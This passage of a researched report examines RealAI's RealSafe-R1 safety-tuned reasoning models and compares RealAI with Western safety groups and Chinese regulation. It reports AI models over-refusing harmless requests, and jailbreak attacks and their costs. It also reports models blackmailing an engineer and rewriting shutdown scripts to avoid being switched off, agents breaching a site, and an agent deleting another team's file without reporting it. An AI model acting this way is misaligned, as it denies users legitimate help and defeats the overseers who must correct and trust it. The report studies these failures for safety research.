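Another Tsinghua lab, working with Huawei, soon tested that explanation. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained 7B models with and without 100 harmless examples. Adding the examples kept over-refusal at 12% or below, compared with as much as 54.7% without them, and made attacks only slightly more successful. The result probably overstates the benefit, because the 100 examples came from XSTest and the team measured over-refusal on the other 150 harmless prompts in the same set. Still, it supports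 the RealSafe-R1 team's explanation.

They also retested the released RealSafe-R1 models on 50 harmful questions. PAIR succeeded against the 7B model in 8% of cases and the 32B model in 12%, compared with 42% and 46% for STAR-1, a competing set of safety-tuned R1 models. This is the best outside evidence that RealSafe-R1's protection works.

Their over-refusal figures are harder to reconcile with RealAI's. They found a rate of 16.0% for the 32B model, close to RealAI's 18.8%, but only 36.0% for the 7B model, where RealAI had reported 88.8%. Differences in scoring probably explain some of the gap, since even the unmodified 7B model refused 8.4% of harmless prompts in RealAI's study and 0.8% in theirs. The model may also have changed. RealAI's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists two updates to the 7B model within about ten days of its release, though these may have changed only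 the documentation. Even the lower figure of 36% is far too high for most uses.

RealSafe-R1's most useful contribution may be its one-paragraph instruction. Zhang, Loye and colleagues used it to generate their own training data, which they compared with data that R1 had written without special instructions. Averaged over four models, the PAIR attack succeeded 63% of the time after training on the plain data and 26% after training on the data generated with RealAI's instruction. A stricter version, which told R1 not to look for alternative ways of fulfilling a bad request, lowered the rate to 13%. The training needed only 1,000 safety examples, and very short reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning.

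Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, offer a reason why training on perfect refusals goes wrong. They scored each step in the reasoning of STAR-1, which uses the same general approach. In many bad refusals, the reasoning began helpfully, raised one unnecessary doubt and then built on that doubt until the model refused. The model had been trained only on flawless reasoning, so it had never learned to recover from a mistake. Their training examples therefore contain deliberate errors followed by corrections. With 1,000 of these examples, they report results comparable to those of models trained on 15,000, the size of RealSafe-R1's training set.

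Over-refusal isn't unique to RealAI's model. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studied harmful requests scattered in fragments through a long text. It found that two other safety-tuned versions of the same 7B model refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts, up from 1.6% before the tuning. *STAR-S* (2026) found that RealSafe-R1 did well against most jailbreaks but struggled with CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task.

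Other researchers use RealSafe-R1 as a standard comparison model, and some have borrowed from it. That is a respectable result for a simple experiment, but later work has surpassed it. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports safety training on a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, about twenty times the size of the largest RealSafe-R1, with harmless data included from the start.

### Whose research it is

*RealSafe-R1*, *STAIR* and the Bard study do not identify anyone who works only for RealAI. *RealSafe-R1* has six authors, who all list a university, and three of them also list RealAI. *STAIR* has ten authors, four of whom list RealAI alongside a university. The Bard study lists Tsinghua and RealAI together for all nine of its authors, without matching individuals to institutions.

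Zhu Jun is one of the four authors with a RealAI affiliation in *STAIR*, so his connection with the company is formal, although the paper doesn't give his position. Dong Yinpeng, the first author of the Bard study and the last author of *RealSafe-R1*, lists both RealAI and Tsinghua in *STAIR*, but only Tsinghua in *RealSafe-R1* two months later. Two of the authors with a RealAI affiliation come from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang universities, which would fit internships or joint projects.

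The code for the Bard study and *STAIR* is in a Tsinghua group's repository, while the RealSafe-R1 models are on RealAI's own page. It is therefore fair to call the first two Tsinghua research with RealAI's participation. RealAI has a stronger claim to RealSafe-R1, which carries its brand. It isn't clear from the papers who paid for the computing or who had the ideas. Press coverage tends to credit the university. The South China Morning Post, for example, attributed the Bard study to Zhu Jun and Su Hang of Tsinghua.

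### Third-generation AI and Tian Tian's warning

Zhang Bo's "third-generation AI", which would combine written knowledge with learning from data, is the most ambitious idea to come from the people around RealAI. Bard's failure to recognise a panda illustrates the weakness he wants to fix. A system that has learned only from examples can miss an obvious object because of changes a person would barely notice.

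But the experiments don't test Zhang Bo's proposed solution, and RealSafe-R1 even moved away from it. Written safety policies are the closest thing in this research to hand-written knowledge, and the team dropped them because R1's reasoning got around them. OpenAI kept its policies and trained its models to apply them, which is arguably closer to what Zhang Bo recommends. There is also little sign that his theory of third-generation AI spread with the research. Zhang, Loye and colleagues, who borrowed the most from RealSafe-R1, reused its instruction but not the theory.

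Tian Tian's 2024 warning that there may be no second chance to build a safety system for superintelligence has even less to do with these papers, which all deal with people who deceive or misuse a model. Making a model refuse to help a criminal is a different problem from controlling a system more capable than its makers. Many AI researchers have issued similar warnings, so it would be hard to trace anyone's later views to Tian. His newer interest in robots could bring the company's research closer to physical danger, but it is uncertain whether RealAI has published any experiments on robots.

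## How RealAI's work differs from that of Western AI safety organisations

RealAI's papers deal with misuse, while many of the best-known Western safety researchers worry more about what a model might do on its own. This difference has led to a simple contrast in which China works on robustness and the West works on alignment. The contrast is partly true of RealAI, but it usually compares a vendor with organisations that aren't vendors.

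It is fairer to compare RealAI with several kinds of Western organisation. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, employs alignment researchers who study its own products. METR and FAR.AI are non-profits in Berkeley, California, that test other organisations' models. Gray Swan, an American company, sells tests and protection for AI systems, so its business is the closest to RealAI's.

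| | Failure it tries to prevent | Who pays | What it publishes | Who acts on the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealAI | Outsiders fool or misuse a customer's AI | Customers and investors | Joint papers with universities, the RealSafe-R1 models | The customer |
| Anthropic's alignment researchers | Claude itself behaves badly | Anthropic | Methods and results, but not the models | Anthropic, when it trains the next Claude |
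| METR and FAR.AI | Agents deceive their users; safeguards fail | Mostly donors | Results for named models | Developers and governments, if they choose to |
| Gray Swan | Misuse, and cheating by agents | Customers and investors | Scores for named models, but not the test questions | Developers and Gray Swan's customers |

### Anthropic's question: does good behaviour carry over?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to stop him from shutting them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues looked for training that would prevent this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested models with "honeypots", scenarios that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The temptation comes from the situation rather than from a harmful request, so a model that has only learned to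 refuse such requests may still act unethically.

The team first generated scenarios similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime), the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The team then generated new examples with an extra instruction that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3%.

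The one-paragraph instruction behind RealSafe-R1 improved its training data in much the same way. On two quite different problems, models learned more from examples with good reasoning than from examples with only a good outcome.

Kutasov and colleagues also asked whether the improvement would carry over to situations unlike the training data. When they trained on near-copies of the test, it mostly didn't. Bad behaviour became rarer in the honeypots but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had gone through this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor Opus 4.5. This kind of training can even do harm, because the test stops detecting a problem that is still there.

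The team therefore tried conversations in which the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of honeypots, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

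The narrower test in *RealSafe-R1* measured how often models trained to refuse harmful requests and jailbreaks would refuse others of the same kind. The models did worse on requests that real people had sent to ChatGPT, which fits Anthropic's finding that training works best on cases similar to its examples. The smaller models' over-refusal of harmless requests is also a failure to generalise.

RealAI's work is easier to check, however. Anyone can download the RealSafe-R1 models and retest them, as another Tsinghua lab did. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's training on Claude, and the company has an interest in good results. But Anthropic can apply a finding to its next model. RealAI doesn't control what DeepSeek trains, so it could only offer a modified copy and hope people would use it.

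### What donors' money buys

METR studies agents that exceed their instructions or mislead the people they work for. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent did both. In five cases, the agent did something that could have fooled the user even if they had looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

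METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents breached the Hugging Face site. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) reconstructs the agents' main actions, beginning with a message board that they set up. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI also redacted some of the figures. Even with these gaps, the report is a detailed outside account of a named company's failure. A bank that hires RealAI would probably not want anyone to publish a similar account of its own failures.

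FAR.AI, by contrast, works on the same subject as RealAI. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four American models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak". It defines this as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Breaking the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 in every field cost $58, and breaking those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the cost of finding one at more than $14,000. These are estimates for a low-effort attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and an expert could probably do better.

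FAR.AI's work also shows that a refusal rate means little by itself. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made directly, but their attacks on its safeguards succeeded at least 98% of the time in every field. RealSafe-R1's perfect score on unaltered prompts is likewise less informative than its scores under attack.

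FAR.AI tells developers about weaknesses they can fix and publishes those they can't, such as flaws in open models that people have already downloaded. It has also drafted a minimum standard that governments could require when they buy AI, which includes only defences that some developers already use. As a non-profit, FAR.AI can't make anyone adopt this standard, whereas RealAI's customers have already paid to have their problems fixed.

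The non-profits are not entirely independent of the industry either. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, supports Redwood Research, which also investigated the Hugging Face breach, with a $36 million grant. The next wave of funding depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies, so some safety organisations may soon rely for their budgets on the success of the companies they monitor.

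### Gray Swan and the deepfake detectors

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists safety results for 78 model releases on 17 benchmarks. Several of the benchmarks resemble RealAI's red-teaming. In one test, attackers try to get help with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes another benchmark, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work, with no attacker involved. It has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments. In one, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gray Swan files this benchmark under loss of control, so a commercial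 security firm can work on that problem as well as on robustness.

The company gets many of its attacks from public contests, and has paid out more than $1 million in prizes. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. RealAI's red-team model attacks models automatically, which is cheaper, but thousands of people competing for money will probably find tricks that one model wouldn't.

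Gray Swan has a conflict of interest similar to RealAI's, because both firms sell protection and benefit when models look weak. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes the scores hard for outsiders to check. But it names the models it tests and publishes their scores, and RealAI does not appear to have a similar public record. The reason may be commercial, since public rankings are good advertising to frontier developers, who compare themselves with one another, but matter less to a bank that wants to prevent fraud.

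RealAI's deepfake business has close Western equivalents. Reality Defender, a New York company, sells detection to banks and governments and has built a tool that warns users about deepfakes in Zoom calls, much as RealAI's RealBelieve does. Few people would call it an alignment organisation or treat it as evidence that Americans neglect alignment. Much of the supposed difference between China and the West disappears when RealAI is compared with Western vendors.

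### Chinese work on deception and loss of control

The contrast also leaves out much Chinese research. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses models in seven risk areas, including strategic deception and AI research that escapes human supervision. The lab wrote the underlying framework with Concordia AI. The Cognitive Revolution lists Chinese papers on self-replication and on models that behave better when they recognise a test, and finds close Western parallels for nearly all of them. At the opening of Tsinghua's AI safety hub, speakers credited METR, Redwood Research and others in their slides as inspiration.

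Researchers around RealAI have at least a slight link to the Western non-profits. *RealSafe-R1*'s last author, Dong Yinpeng, has a profile on FAR.AI's website, though he may only have taken part in one of its events.

Chinese developers have begun to pay for such tests too. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. Concordia says that the two sides agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek had no say over the findings. In the tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. It often identified the situation as a test, so these rates may not reflect its behaviour elsewhere.

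The assessment also provides evidence about guardrails, the kind of product RealAI sells, though as far as is known it didn't test RealAI's own. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails improved robustness by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk. This suggests that a good filter prevents a lot of harm but that a determined attacker still gets some requests through.

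The remaining difference is largely scale. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They say project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on capabilities and regard delays as too costly. CMLKevin and Sun run a Chinese safety community and are seeking donations, so they have some reason to stress the shortage, but they also teach employees of these companies and so may have inside knowledge.

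Chinese developers also publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis could find a published safety result for only 31 of them, and nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. Because the count goes back to 2021, it also includes many models that posed little danger, and there is no equivalent figure for American companies. The Cognitive Revolution counted by company and found a much higher share, with five of ten publishing safety evaluations.

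### Why China has few equivalents of METR

The Cognitive Revolution's host regards China's lack of safety non-profits as its deepest structural difference from the United States. In the United States, a few people with an unpopular idea can pursue it for a decade if they persuade one rich donor to fund them. In China, universities do the corresponding work, so researchers have their university careers to consider. One professor who had published widely on AI safety was surprised to hear that Americans discuss their personal estimates of the probability of doom over lunch.

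Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. According to EconoTimes, a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to pass through the partner's bank account. Domestic giving is large, at 151 billion yuan in 2023. About a tenth of it went to scientific research, but nobody knows how much of that went to AI safety.

Regulation also pushes Chinese work towards products like RealAI's. Chinese rules mostly apply to the service that a company offers, while American debates about open models tend to focus on what the most malicious user could do with a downloaded copy. A guardrail suits the Chinese approach well because it stays in place as long as a bank or ministry runs the service, but it does nothing about a copy that someone runs without it. China regulates services partly because few people can run the largest models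 at home. The authorities also believe they could shut down an unregistered service, though that confidence is much less justified outside China.

RealAI may also differ from Western organisations in how it prefers to shape a model's behaviour. The Cognitive Revolution found that Chinese researchers generally prefer clear rules and reliable compliance to giving a model a character of its own. RealSafe-R1's instruction to refuse obvious dangers and otherwise help fits this preference. Anthropic's constitution relies much more on the model's own judgement.

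### How Chinese and American models compare

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform scores each model separately on dangerous capabilities and safety. A model is a greater concern if it is highly capable and poorly protected. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first edition, which covered 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk. The Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax became riskier and then improved in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Biological risk rose for Tencent's Hunyuan, but loss-of-control risk rose most sharply for Grok, an American model.

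By mid-2026 the platform covered 47 models, and American models scored clearly better on average than Chinese ones. The Cognitive Revolution podcast points out that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of that lead, and that the other American companies look much more like the Chinese ones. Anthropic sponsored the episode, which is a reason for caution, but the scores come from Concordia in Beijing, and FAR.AI's jailbreak-resistance tests also ranked OpenAI and Anthropic first, followed by Gemini and Grok, then Chinese models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one company each from the United States, China and Europe.

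RealAI's methods address only part of what these scores measure. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Refusal training and filters of the kind RealAI develops mainly help with misuse. If the trend continues, RealAI's products will address a shrinking share of the problem unless the company moves into testing agents.

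### Safety rules and political control

Some critics doubt that Chinese AI safety is really about safety. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argues that the official standards put regime security first. A standard from March 2025 lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, which a body central to the drafting helped produce, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

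Colville also tested the results by asking three Chinese models, in English, for exchange programmes that help to preserve Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named no programmes and praised the government's efforts, while Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some but also recommended government initiatives. A Western safety researcher would count the first two answers as over-refusal, but they were correct under the sample questions.

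The usual reply is that the same system also does much else. Colville himself accepts that some of the 31 risks match international standards. The podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* mentions rules against scams on the elderly and a ban on AI companions for minors. According to Concordia, China's AI regulator flagged loss of control and biological risks in September 2026. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also describes Chinese policymakers as preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about. The podcast's host thinks the cynical reading of "loss of control" as loss of social control is incomplete but not wrong. That seems fair, since President Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech called for keeping AI itself under human control.

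Both sides have a point, but the political requirements are more concrete. They include categories, question banks and a filing procedure, whereas much of the evidence on loss of control consists of speeches, warnings and frameworks. A Chinese chatbot's approval is therefore better evidence that it avoids forbidden topics than that its developer could control a dangerous agent.

RealAI's part in political content control is mostly unknown. It helps clients with their filings, which involve tests for forbidden content, and sells guardrails meant to keep output within the rules. It also had some part in drafting a generative AI safety standard, but it is unconfirmed whether this is the one Colville criticises. The same filter can block bomb recipes or questions about Taiwan, depending on which topics it is set to block. There is no public evidence of which political topics, if any, RealAI's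 filters block, or whether the company or its customers choose them.
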